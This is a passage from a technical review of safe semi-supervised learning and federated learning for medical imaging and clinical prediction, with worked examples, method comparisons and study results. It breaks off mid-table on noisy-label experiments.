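Here N_U is the number of unlabeled examples and N is the total number of examples. For a group with 20 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.07, compared with 0.66 for the 20 labels alone. Adding the unlabeled examples removes most of the small-sample uncertainty, but almost all of the labeled-only model's errors carry over. By these bounds, unlabeled data starts to do harm when the labeled-only model gets about 60% of the group wrong. The bounds are loose, so the real threshold could be quite different.

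Some methods avoid pseudo-labels for rare classes. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that noisy pseudo-labels can still help if the confident examples of a rare class are surrounded by others of the same class, because consistency training then spreads the right label. Small lung collapses may not meet this condition, since the images most like them may show healthy lungs.

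### When the pool doesn't match the task

An unlabeled pool can differ from the labeled images in several ways. It may include classes that the task doesn't cover, such as hand X-rays misfiled as chest X-rays. It may contain the right classes in different proportions, for example if it comes from an emergency department that sees many more collapsed lungs. Or its images may have been taken under different conditions, for example at a hospital that uses portable machines.

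In *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024) turned unlabeled CIFAR-10 images gray while keeping the labeled ones in color. FixMatch scored 55.1% when all the unlabeled images were in color and 43.0% at worst, below the 47.3% from labeled-only training. Part of the drop came from losing the useful color images that the gray ones replaced. But losing the whole unlabeled pool should only have lowered FixMatch's score to about 47%, so the gray images probably did harm themselves. The damage depends on the task. When Jia and colleagues truncated the unlabeled texts in a news classification task, FixMatch's worst score was 85.8%, still above the 84.4% from labeled-only training.

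### Do unknown classes do harm?

Earlier studies concluded that unknown classes in the unlabeled pool reduce accuracy, but they kept the pool the same size by replacing relevant images with irrelevant ones. If 60% of a pool of 10,000 relevant images is replaced this way, the pool gains 6,000 irrelevant images and loses 6,000 relevant ones, and either change could explain a drop in accuracy.

In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of unlabeled images from unseen classes. Models had to recognize five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 100 labels. The researchers kept the unlabeled images from those five classes fixed and added between none and all of the available images from the other five, averaging three runs at each level. Training on labeled data alone scored 61.7%. UASD and OpenMatch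 are methods designed to handle unknown classes.

| Method | None added | 20% added | 50% added | All added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 51.4% | 36.5% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 63.8% |
| SoftMatch | 76.4% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 60.7% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 47.3% |

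He and colleagues conclude that unknown classes don't necessarily do harm and can even help. This is true in some cases. Adding images of one class raised FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to 71.0%, although adding images of another lowered it to 50.4%. But most methods in the table lost accuracy as irrelevant images were added, even though no relevant ones were removed. The better-controlled test therefore mostly supports the earlier conclusion.

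Whether a drop in performance matters depends on the baseline. With all the irrelevant images added, FlexMatch was 13 points worse than with a clean unlabeled pool but still slightly better than labeled-only training, while FixMatch was 25 points worse than labeled-only training.

### Can accuracy hide the damage?

In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) also kept the relevant images fixed. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 50,000 relevant unlabeled images, and added up to 50,000 irrelevant ones. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five random seeds. The similar images came from CIFAR-100. DS3L is another method designed to handle unknown classes.

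| Method | Clean pool | Half similar images | Half house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3 ± 4.3% | 62.5 ± 2.1% | 70.5 ± 5.6% |
| FlexMatch | 79.2 ± 2.7% | 64.3 ± 1.8% | 69.4 ± 4.4% |
| SoftMatch | 72.7 ± 2.6% | 60.0 ± 3.8% | 68.8 ± 4.6% |
| DS3L | 72.5 ± 6.5% | 61.6 ± 3.5% | 70.2 ± 2.4% |

Similar images clearly hurt all four methods. With house numbers, FixMatch's accuracy barely moved, but its predictions crowded into fewer classes. The study measures this with a class concentration index:

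CCI = Σ_c p̄(c) ln(K p̄(c))

Here p̄(c) is the average probability the model gives class c over a batch of unlabeled images, and K is the number of classes. The index is 0 if the model uses all ten classes equally and 2.3 if it uses only one. For FixMatch, it rose from 0.14 to 0.55, the value it would have if one class took about half of the predictions. Chen, Fu and colleagues call this accuracy masking, meaning that test accuracy looks stable although training has already deteriorated.

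The evidence for masking is weak. FixMatch's results varied so much between seeds that the 0.8-point difference could reflect anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6.5. FlexMatch's accuracy fell by almost 10 points with the same house numbers, so accuracy did reveal the problem there. The study also reports each run's best accuracy at any point in training but measures concentration over the last ten passes, so a late fall in accuracy wouldn't show.

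A higher index is better evidence that the pool contains something unexpected than that the model has become worse at its task. Half of the pool consists of house numbers, and the model has to assign them to some class. If it assigned them all to one class and still spread the relevant images evenly, the index would be 0.63.

In a harder test on CIFAR-100, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2% as images of house numbers grew to half of the unlabeled pool. The study describes this as largely stable, but accuracy varied by only about 1 point across random seeds, so the 4-point drop is clear.

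Even this design doesn't keep everything else equal. Each training step uses 448 unlabeled images. If they are drawn at random from a pool that is half irrelevant, only about 224 of them are relevant. FlexMatch lost 8 to 10 points whether the added images were house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise, which could mean that it simply saw too few relevant images.

The two studies also had conflicting results about which images do more harm. He and colleagues found that handwritten digits hurt FlexMatch more than similar photographs did, but the *C-Score* study found the reverse. The studies used different networks, tasks and amounts of contamination, so developers can't assume that either kind of image is harmless.

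### What "safe" requires

Semi-supervised learning is safe in the strict sense if the resulting model is no worse than one trained only on the labeled data. No method can guarantee this from the data alone, because the same data can fit both a case where the unlabeled data helps and one where it harms, as in the earlier example of the two X-ray machines. A guarantee requires an assumption about how the unlabeled data relates to the labels, or enough labeled examples to check the result.

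Prediction-powered inference is one way to use labeled examples as a check. It measures how misleading the pseudo-labels are on those examples and corrects the loss accordingly:

corrected loss = pseudo-label loss on the pool + (true-label loss − pseudo-label loss on the labeled examples)

If the pseudo-label loss is 0.10 on the pool and 0.12 on the labeled images, and the loss against the experts' labels is 0.25, the corrected loss is 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.23. The corrected loss is right on average, however bad the pseudo-labels are, if the labeled images are a random sample of the same population and weren't used to train the model that made the pseudo-labels. With only 20 small collapses, though, the corrected loss could be far off for that group. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) adds that earlier analyses of such methods apply only at an optimum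 that training never exactly reaches.

A method can also avoid harm by making little or no use of the unlabeled data. In the test by He and colleagues, UASD stayed within 0.2 points of labeled-only training no matter how many irrelevant images they added, but it never improved on that baseline.

### Filtering and calibration

Many researchers use "safe" more loosely, for methods that try to filter out unknown classes. Bae, Kim and Do (2025), in *CaliMatch*, argue that such filters fail because networks are overconfident, both about an image's class and about whether it belongs to any known class. CaliMatch corrects both kinds of confidence during training:

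1. Train a classifier, which gives the probability p(k) of each class k on the assumption that the image belongs to a known class. Alongside it, train a detector that gives a separate probability q(k) that the image really belongs to class k.
2. Group labeled validation images by the model's confidence and measure how often it is right in each group.
3. Use that accuracy as the target for training images with similar confidence. If the model is right on 85% of validation images in the top confidence group, the target for the correct class is 0.85 instead of 1. The detector gets targets of its own in the same way.
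4. Accept an unlabeled image only if its highest p(k) exceeds 0.95 and Σ p(k)q(k) exceeds 0.5.
5. Train on the accepted images as in FixMatch.

Suppose the classifier gives a misfiled hand X-ray probabilities of 0.97 for "collapsed" and 0.03 for "healthy", and the detector gives the same two classes 0.40 and 0.10. FixMatch would accept the image, but CaliMatch would reject it because 0.97 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.10 is only 0.39.

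On CIFAR-10 with 60% unknown classes in the pool, CaliMatch scored 87.6%, FixMatch 85.5% and labeled-only training 77.0%. CaliMatch's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.029, compared with 0.115 for OpenMatch, a similar method without the calibration. However, FixMatch also beat labeled-only training in all eight of the paper's main comparisons, so these results don't show that CaliMatch prevents harm where FixMatch would cause it.

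*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave CaliMatch a harder test, in which the unlabeled pool included unknown classes and had uneven numbers of examples from the known ones. With ten labels per class on house numbers, CaliMatch scored 55.6 ± 14.8%, while FixMatch scored 89.7%. With 25 labels per class, CaliMatch scored 90.7%. Calibration needs labels, so it may be least reliable when there are few of them.

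### Checking gradients

Another approach leaves the images alone and checks the direction in which they push the model. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, calculate one gradient from the labeled images, g_s, and another from the unlabeled ones, g_u. If the two conflict, meaning that g_s · g_u is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

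g_u(corrected) = g_u − ((g_u · g_s) / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

If g_s is (1, 0) and g_u is (−0.5, 1), the corrected g_u is (0, 1). The unlabeled images can still change the model, but no longer in a direction that opposes the labeled ones. Adding this step to existing methods raised accuracy by up to 2 points and made training about 11% slower.

Chen, Shao and colleagues also found that irrelevant images mostly add random noise, while relevant but difficult images with wrong pseudo-labels often push the model in the opposite direction from the labeled data. For the hospitals, this suggests that mislabeled small collapses could do more harm than a few misfiled hand X-rays.

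The guarantee is only that a small enough step won't raise the loss on the current labeled batch. The finished model may still do poorly on new patients. About a quarter of random batches of 64 expert-read images would contain no small collapse, and once the network has memorized the labeled images, g_s is close to zero and offers little protection. Fix-A-Step, an earlier method that also compares gradients, fell from 66.2% to 50.9% in tests by He and colleagues, well below labeled-only training.

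### Signals to monitor and when to stop

Whichever of these methods the hospitals use, they still need to compare the resulting model with one trained only on labeled data. They can also watch for problems during training.

| Signal | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted pseudo-labels that are "collapsed" | 4.3%, when about 10% of patients have a collapse | The model skips or mislabels collapses |
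| The same share over time | It keeps falling | Confirmation bias |
| Acceptance rate by hospital, machine and type of image | One source stands out | The pool doesn't match the labeled images |
| Pseudo-labels that contradict the extracted labels | "Healthy" where the report mentions a collapse | Missed collapses |
| Sensitivity on held-out expert-read images | Lower than for labeled-only training | The pool is doing harm |

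Experts can find errors quickly by checking the contradictions. Of the 1,500 collapses that the model labeled healthy, the extraction program would have marked about 750 as collapsed, because it misses 60% of small collapses and 10% of the rest. It would also have wrongly marked about 1,440 of the correctly labeled healthy lungs as collapsed. Experts reading all 2,190 images at six seconds each would find half of the mislabeled collapses in under four hours.

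For the decision to stop, the hospitals could use the following rule:

1. Divide the 1,000 expert-read training images into five parts and rotate them between training and testing, as in confident learning. Leave the separate test set alone.
2. Train the labeled-only baseline this way, and record its sensitivity at a fixed specificity, with small collapses counted separately.
3. Before using the pool, decide how much lower sensitivity may fall during training, for example 2 percentage points.
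4. Train the semi-supervised model on the same parts and test it at regular intervals. Stop if it falls below the limit twice in a row.
5. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds. Keep the baseline unless the semi-supervised model is better overall and no worse on small collapses.

This test would include about 100 collapses, 20 of them small. Even if the semi-supervised model caught every collapse that the baseline caught, it could still newly miss up to 3% of all collapses and 14% of small ones in future patients, at 95% confidence. If that risk is too high, the hospitals need more expert-labeled small collapses before they train on the pool.

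## Training across sites that cannot pool their data

The calculations so far have treated the hospitals' 100,000 X-rays as one collection, but the hospitals can't pool them and would have to train a shared model with federated learning. That model can perform almost as well as one trained on pooled data, but it can also perform worse than a model that one hospital trained alone.

### A few institutions or millions of devices

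*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-silo federated learning, where the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, from cross-device federated learning, where they are phones or other small devices.

| | Institutions | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Almost always online | Only a fraction at any time |
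| Participation | Can join every round and keep information between rounds | Usually join only once |
| Reliability | Relatively high | 5% or more drop out of each round |
| Usual bottleneck | Computation or communication | Communication |

A typical device federation uses 50 to 5,000 phones per round and trains for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Labels on phones often come from ordinary use, such as the next word a person types, while hospitals have to produce theirs.

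### Federated averaging step by step

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), which works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital, or to a random sample of phones.
2. Each client k makes E passes through its own nₖ examples in batches of B, updating the model after each batch. This takes about E × nₖ / B steps.
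3. Each client sends its trained parameters, wₖ, back to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

The average in step 4 is

w(new) = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where n is the number of examples that the participating clients hold in total. Suppose hospitals 1 to 4 have 50,000, 30,000, 15,000 and 5,000 X-rays, and return the values 0.40, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.80 for one parameter. The new value is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.44 + 0.15 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.45. Hospital 4 has little influence, even if it is the only one with a certain type of X-ray machine. The weights also ignore label quality, so a large hospital with bad labels has a large influence.

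McMahan and colleagues trained two neural networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits, then averaged their parameters. The averaged network was far worse than either original when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg relies on the second result, since all clients start each round from the same model.

If every client takes one step on all its data, averaging the results is the same as taking one step on the pooled data. Extra local steps reduce the number of rounds, and therefore the communication. The next table shows how many rounds a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on images of handwritten digits spread over 100 clients. McMahan and colleagues either shuffled the images before dividing them or divided them so that most clients had only two of the ten digits.

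| Local steps per round | Shuffled data | Mostly two digits per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 34 | 350 |
| 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

Local training saved far more communication when clients had similar data. With dissimilar data, five local steps were worse than one. However, dissimilar clients don't always slow training. In a test on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, FedAvg gained more from local training when each client held one role's lines than when the lines were shuffled, possibly because some roles had a lot of text.

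### How sites differ

Researchers call differences between clients' data heterogeneity, or describe the data as non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, list slower and less stable training among its effects, along with bias toward clients that have more data. The four hospitals could differ in several ways:

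| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Label proportions | An emergency hospital sees collapsed lungs in 20% of X-rays, the others in 8% |
| Image characteristics | One hospital mostly uses portable machines |
| Amount of data | One hospital has ten times as many X-rays as another |
| Labeling rules | One hospital labels what the image shows, another what the patient's record says |

Different labeling rules are the hardest to deal with, because the same image can have two labels. If two equally weighted hospitals have identical images of a small collapse, and one always labels them "collapsed" while the other always labels them "healthy", the best a shared model can do is output 0.5. More data from both hospitals would not change this. The hospitals need to agree on a definition or train separate models.

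With the other differences, one model can in principle serve every hospital, because the same image still has the same correct answer. But its confidence estimates may need adjusting at each hospital, because an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be a collapse where collapses are common.

Jimenez and colleagues note that few public datasets come from real federations, so researchers usually split an ordinary dataset such as CIFAR-10 among simulated clients. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 107 healthcare studies and found that most considered only one kind of heterogeneity. Real hospitals can differ in all four ways at once.

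### Client drift

Suppose two hospitals of equal size train a model with a single parameter, w. Hospital A's loss is ½w², which is lowest at 0. Hospital B's loss is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and rises four times as steeply. The joint loss is their average:

f(w) = ½ [½w² + 2(w − 10)²]

Its gradient is ½ [w + 4(w − 10)], which is zero when 5w = 40. The best shared value is therefore 8, which is closer to B's optimum than to A's because B's loss rises faster with distance from its optimum.

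If both hospitals train until their own loss stops falling, A returns 0 and B returns 10. The server averages these to get 5, where the joint loss is 31.25, compared with 20 at the joint optimum of 8. The average misses the optimum because it ignores how steeply each hospital's loss rises. Further rounds don't help, since each hospital reaches its own optimum from any starting point.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this movement toward local optima "client drift" in *SCAFFOLD*. They prove that it can slow FedAvg even when every client joins every round and computes each gradient on all its data.

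Taking fewer local steps reduces the drift but requires more communication. The table shows the two-hospital example with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.

| Local steps per round | Final shared value | Rounds to get within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 16 |
| 2 | 7.71 | 9 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 3 |
| 50 | 5.01 | 1 |

The loss stabilizes in every row, so a stable loss doesn't show that the shared model has reached the joint optimum. A smaller learning rate also reduces drift, but it slows training. Taking fewer local steps is the simplest remedy for four hospitals whose network connections can handle many communication rounds, but it is harder for phones.

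### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, penalizes each client for moving far from the model it received, wₜ:

local objective = local loss + (μ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

A larger μ holds the clients closer together. If hospitals A and B minimize this objective fully in every round, the shared value settles at 40(1 + μ)/(8 + 5μ), which is 5 without the penalty, 6.15 with μ = 1 and 7.59 with μ = 10. Starting from 0, getting within 0.1 of the final value takes 4 rounds with μ = 1 and 21 with μ = 10. Developers have to choose μ, which involves much the same trade-off as taking fewer local steps.

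FedProx also lets slow clients return partly trained models, whereas FedAvg systems often drop those clients. Li, Sahu and colleagues report that FedProx improved accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in highly heterogeneous settings. Some of that gain may come from keeping the slow clients' work, and this would matter less to four hospitals with reliable computers. Karimireddy and colleagues found no theoretical advantage for FedProx over FedAvg in convergence speed when clients have very similar optima.

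SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, corrects the direction of each local step:

w ← w − η (gᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c)

Here gᵢ(w) is client i's gradient, cᵢ is an estimate of that gradient from an earlier round, and c is the average of all clients' estimates. At the joint optimum of 8, hospital A's gradient is 8 and hospital B's is −8. If the estimates equal these values, c is 0, and the corrected gradients are w − 8 for A and 4(w − 10) + 8 = 4(w − 8) for B. Both are zero at 8, so both hospitals now train toward the joint optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction by this property.

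The hospitals don't know the right corrections at first, so they have to estimate them. If they base their estimates on the previous round's shared model and take ten local steps per round with a learning rate of 0.1, the shared value goes from 0 to 5.0, 9.9, 9.2 and 7.7. From the eighth round on, it stays within 0.1 of 8. FedAvg takes 16 rounds to get that close with one local step per round, and never gets that close with ten.

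SCAFFOLD roughly doubles the communication per round because the client and server each send an extra set of numbers as large as the model. Each client must also store its own correction between rounds. Hospitals can do this, but a phone that joins only once has no correction from an earlier round to use.

### Personalized models

Correcting client drift gives the best compromise between the hospitals, but that compromise may suit neither. At w = 8, hospital A's loss is 32 and hospital B's is 8, although each could reach 0 with its own value of w. A personalized method gives each site its own model, which still benefits from the other sites' data.

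The simplest option is for each hospital to fine-tune the finished shared model on its own data. This takes little extra computation and no further communication. In the one-parameter example, enough fine-tuning would bring A back to 0. A large network may keep useful features from the shared model, which is why fine-tuning can beat training only on local data.

Other methods build personalization into the federation. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, point to FedBN, in which each site keeps its own statistics for normalizing the signals inside the network. This can compensate for differences between scanners. They also suggest Ditto, which trains a personal model v alongside the shared one and penalizes the distance between them:

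personal objective = local loss at v + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

With w = 8 and λ = 1, hospital A's personal value would be 4, halfway between the shared value and its own optimum.

Personalization adds safety risks as well as work, since every site has a separate model to test and update. Hindawi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses what it learned from other sites. A hospital might notice this loss only after it buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

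### Six HIV clinics

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the records of 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras (two) and Mexico. The models predicted death within one or three years of starting treatment, and tuberculosis or an AIDS-defining cancer within one year. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 250 random splits of the data.

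| Training | Death, 1 year | Death, 3 years | Cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model at each site | 0.747 | 0.736 | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| FedAvg | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.846 | 0.774 |
| FedProx | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.776 |
| FedProx, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Pooled data | 0.762 | 0.743 | 0.848 | 0.779 |
| Pooled data, fine-tuned | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

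Federated training came close to pooled training on every task. Jackson and colleagues describe it as substantially better than local training, but fine-tuned FedProx improved on local AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.019. FedProx and FedAvg differed by at most 0.003. Part of the gap to local training may come from how the study calculated overall scores. Unlike the single shared model, the six local models were trained separately, so combining their predictions into one ranking, as the study did, lowers the AUROC if one site's model tends to give higher scores than another's.

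The sites also differed in ways the overall scores don't show. Haiti had 13,456 patients and gained almost nothing from federation. It had enough data to train a good model alone, and its epidemic and record-keeping differed from those of the other countries. The Mexican and Honduran sites, with 283 to 1,424 patients, gained much more. But the two Honduran sites recorded only 11 and 13 deaths in the first year, so their results depend on very few people. Cancer data came from only three sites (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

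To separate the effect of size from that of heterogeneity, Jackson and colleagues shuffled all the records into six groups, each the same size as one of the real sites. Small groups generally gained more than large ones, but the groups' gains often differed from those of the real sites, so size was only part of the explanation.

They then divided the Brazilian patients into simulated sites and made the sites increasingly different. FedAvg and FedProx got worse as the differences grew. In the tuberculosis results, local models outperformed FedAvg and roughly matched FedProx when the sites differed most. The study gives no numerical threshold for this crossover, and other hospitals couldn't apply one directly because the study's measure of heterogeneity depends on clusters within the Brazilian data. Pooled training performed best throughout, which suggests that the other sites' data was still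 useful and that federated training did not make full use of it.

The researchers in this study simulated federation by dividing a single dataset by site. Because they already had all the records, they could define the variables the same way everywhere and run a hundred rounds of tuning without needing six clinics to keep their computers online.

### When local models did better

Hindawi and colleagues used a live federation of three sites to train a model to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in 512 brain scans. One site had scans from a trial by the drug company Roche, and the others were academic centers in Switzerland and Germany. The table compares the federated model with a local model on 44 test scans from the Roche site. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and expert outlines, and precision is the share of the predicted area that is lesion.

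| Model | Dice | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Federated | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The federated model found more lesions than the local model but also marked much more healthy tissue as lesion. The local model might also have found more with a lower threshold, so the federated model's higher sensitivity doesn't prove that it was better at recognizing lesions. Differences in annotation style between sites may explain some of the gap. The Swiss site supplied 65% of the training scans, so its style would have had the most influence on the shared model.

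The federated model's Dice scores were 0.71 at the Swiss site and 0.66 at the German one, which had only ten test scans. Hindawi and colleagues did not train local models at either site, so it is unclear whether these sites gained or lost from taking part. Privacy rules also prevented them from training a pooled model for comparison.

Each site made one pass through its data per round. Additional passes caused an abrupt drop in performance, which is consistent with client drift. Running more rounds helped some sites and hurt others. An outage at any of the three sites stopped training for all of them.

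*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) compared local, federated and pooled models on 24,521 intensive care patients. The models predicted whether doctors could lower a ventilator's pressure without having to raise it again. The table gives AUROC on each database's test patients.

| Database | Patients | Local | Federated | Pooled |
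|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 3,347 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 3,494 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg | 1,783 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bern | 10,040 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 5,857 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The local model beat the federated one on every database, and pooling the data didn't improve on local training either. Even Augsburg, which had the fewest patients, didn't benefit from training with the other databases. The databases differed greatly in how often staff recorded measurements, and Bern supplied 57% of the training and test episodes.

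The study's headline figures, 0.81 for pooled training and 0.74 for federated training, make the difference look larger than it is. The pooled figure comes from one combined test set, while the federated figure is an average over the five databases. When averaged over the same databases, the pooled model scored 0.77.

This was another simulation, run on a single computer. The models consisted of decision trees, and the server combined the trees from all sites instead of averaging parameters as FedAvg does. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well FedAvg would have worked, but they show that a federation can leave every participant worse off.

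### From simulation to deployment

Real deployments of federated learning are still rare in published healthcare research. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) found 25 among 772 studies, or 3.2%. The earlier review by Li, Xu and colleagues, covering work up to May 2024, found 10 among 107, or 9.3%. The two reviews selected studies differently, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that deployment has declined.

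Pitsik and colleagues report that real deployments generally performed almost as well as pooled training. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) similarly cites a brain tumor study in which federated training reached 99% of the performance of pooled training. Pitsik and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are infrastructure and organization, not algorithms. The multiple sclerosis study partly supports this, since much of its work went into security, approvals and software at each site. But its federated model also performed worse than a local one. A hospital that can't pool its data needs to compare federated training with the model it could train alone.

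Federated learning across devices has been in everyday use for years. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes small language models that complete, correct and predict text in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Google uses federated learning, with added privacy protection, to adapt these models to what people type.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new system that Google already uses for Gboard. Phones used to calculate model updates themselves, which limited the size of the models and made training depend on when phones were available. Now phones encrypt their training data and upload it to secure server hardware, which can decrypt it only for programs approved in advance. Outsiders can inspect those programs in a public log. Google reports faster training and better accuracy than with the old system.

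This stretches the usual meaning of federated learning. The 2019 definition by Avent and colleagues required raw data to stay with each client, while Google's newer one requires clients to control who can use their data and how. Moving the data to the server could also reduce client drift, because training can then combine examples from many phones at every step without sending a model back and forth. Hospitals might benefit from a similar system, but their privacy rules may not allow even encrypted records to leave the site.

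### Choosing a model for each site

Once the four hospitals have agreed on what counts as a collapsed lung, each could train a local model with the same care as the shared one, fine-tune a copy of the shared model, and test all three on its own expert-read images. Suppose the local and shared models have these sensitivities at the same specificity:

| Hospital | Collapsed lungs | Local model | Shared model |
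|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 78% | 82% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 72% | 79% |
| 4 | 500 | 70% | 55% |
| All | 10,000 | 77.7% | 80.7% |

The shared model catches 300 more collapses overall but 75 fewer at hospital 4. Reporting only the average would make this look like an improvement for everyone. Yet only 17 of the 107 studies that Li, Xu and colleagues reviewed even described how each client's data was split for training and testing.

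The hospitals can use different models. Hospitals 1 to 3 could use the shared one, which is easier to maintain than three separate models. Hospital 4 should use a fine-tuned version if fine-tuning raised its sensitivity to 74%, but keep its local model if fine-tuning reached only 65%. A large site like Haiti may gain little but still contribute data that helps smaller sites, so the partners may need to offer it another reason to join.

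The 1,000 expert-read test images are too few for these decisions. If the hospitals divided them in proportion to size, hospital 4 would get 50 images, about five of which would show a collapse. Dividing them equally would give each hospital about 25 collapses. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have a 95% interval of 61% to 91%. With 1,000 random test images per hospital, the interval would narrow to 71% to 87%, but each hospital would still have only about 20 small collapses to test on.

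## Handling wrong and missing labels in a federation

The shared model in that example caught only 55% of hospital 4's collapsed lungs. Hospital 4 may have unusual patients, or some hospital may have bad labels, but nobody is allowed to look at all the images to find out.

Averaging also spreads one hospital's errors to the others. Suppose hospital 1, which has half the X-rays, labels 60% of its small collapses as healthy, while the others label all of theirs correctly. A model trained only at hospital 2 could learn to give small collapses a confidence near 1, but a shared model that fits everyone's labels would give them 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70.

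Methods for a single dataset often treat a large loss as a sign of a wrong label. *FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is less reliable in a federation, because rare classes and differences between sites also raise the loss. A correctly labeled collapsed lung, imaged on a portable machine whose images the model handles poorly, can have the same loss as a mislabeled healthy lung.

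### Four responses to noisy clients

The server can give suspect clients less weight in the average. FedNoRo (2023) sorts clients into a clean and a noisy group by their losses. It then gives a noisy client less weight the more its model differs from the clean clients' models. In the example above, halving hospital 1's weight would reduce its share of the average from a half to a third and raise the confidence for small collapses from 0.70 to 0.80. But it would also reduce the influence of hospital 1's correct labels. A hospital with correct labels but unusual patients could also look noisy, both by its losses and by its model's difference from the clean clients' models.

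IOP-FL personalizes each client's model during training by mixing the client's own gradients with information from the shared model. This helps if annotators at different sites have different styles, but a personalized model can also learn its site's consistent errors.

FedCorr instead tries to correct the labels:

1. Estimate which clients have noisy labels from a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, which tends to be higher when labels are wrong.
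2. At those clients, separate examples with low losses from those with high losses, as DivideMix does.
3. Replace a suspect label with the shared model's prediction if the model is confident enough.
4. Continue training, with a penalty like FedProx's that depends on the client's estimated noise.

FedSelect keeps the labels but chooses which examples to train on. Each client sets aside some of its data for validation, scores the remaining examples by how they behave during training, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. The scores also affect the client's weight in the average. The validation labels come from the same client, so checking against them can't detect an error that the client makes consistently.

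*Federated learning with noisy labels* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews dozens of such methods and warns that several that judge whole clients need a clean validation set on the server, which a real federation often lacks.

### A test on real annotation errors

Bujotzek and colleagues compared FedAvg with one method of each kind on six medical datasets. The task was segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumor. They split each dataset into three to five simulated clients, mostly by scanner, medical center or a similar property, and tested four scenarios:

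- All training labels are clean.
- Half of the labels at every client are noisy.
- Some clients have only noisy labels and the others only clean ones.
- All training labels are noisy.

For five datasets, each noisy label was one annotator's outline, chosen at random, and each clean label combined several annotators' outlines. For the breast scans, a program drew the noisy outlines and experts drew the clean ones. All tests used clean labels.

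The Dice score compares the predicted area A with the reference area B:

Dice = 2 × (area of overlap) / (area of A + area of B)

If the reference covers 100 pixels, the prediction covers 120, and they share 88, the Dice score is 2 × 88 / 220 = 0.80, or 80 on the scale used below. A perfect match scores 100. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* points out that the score measures agreement with a subjective reference, so a low score can partly reflect a poor reference.

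This table gives FedAvg's Dice scores. The percentages in brackets are the shares of all training images with noisy labels when whole clients were noisy.

| Dataset | Clean | Half noisy at every client | Whole clients noisy | All noisy |
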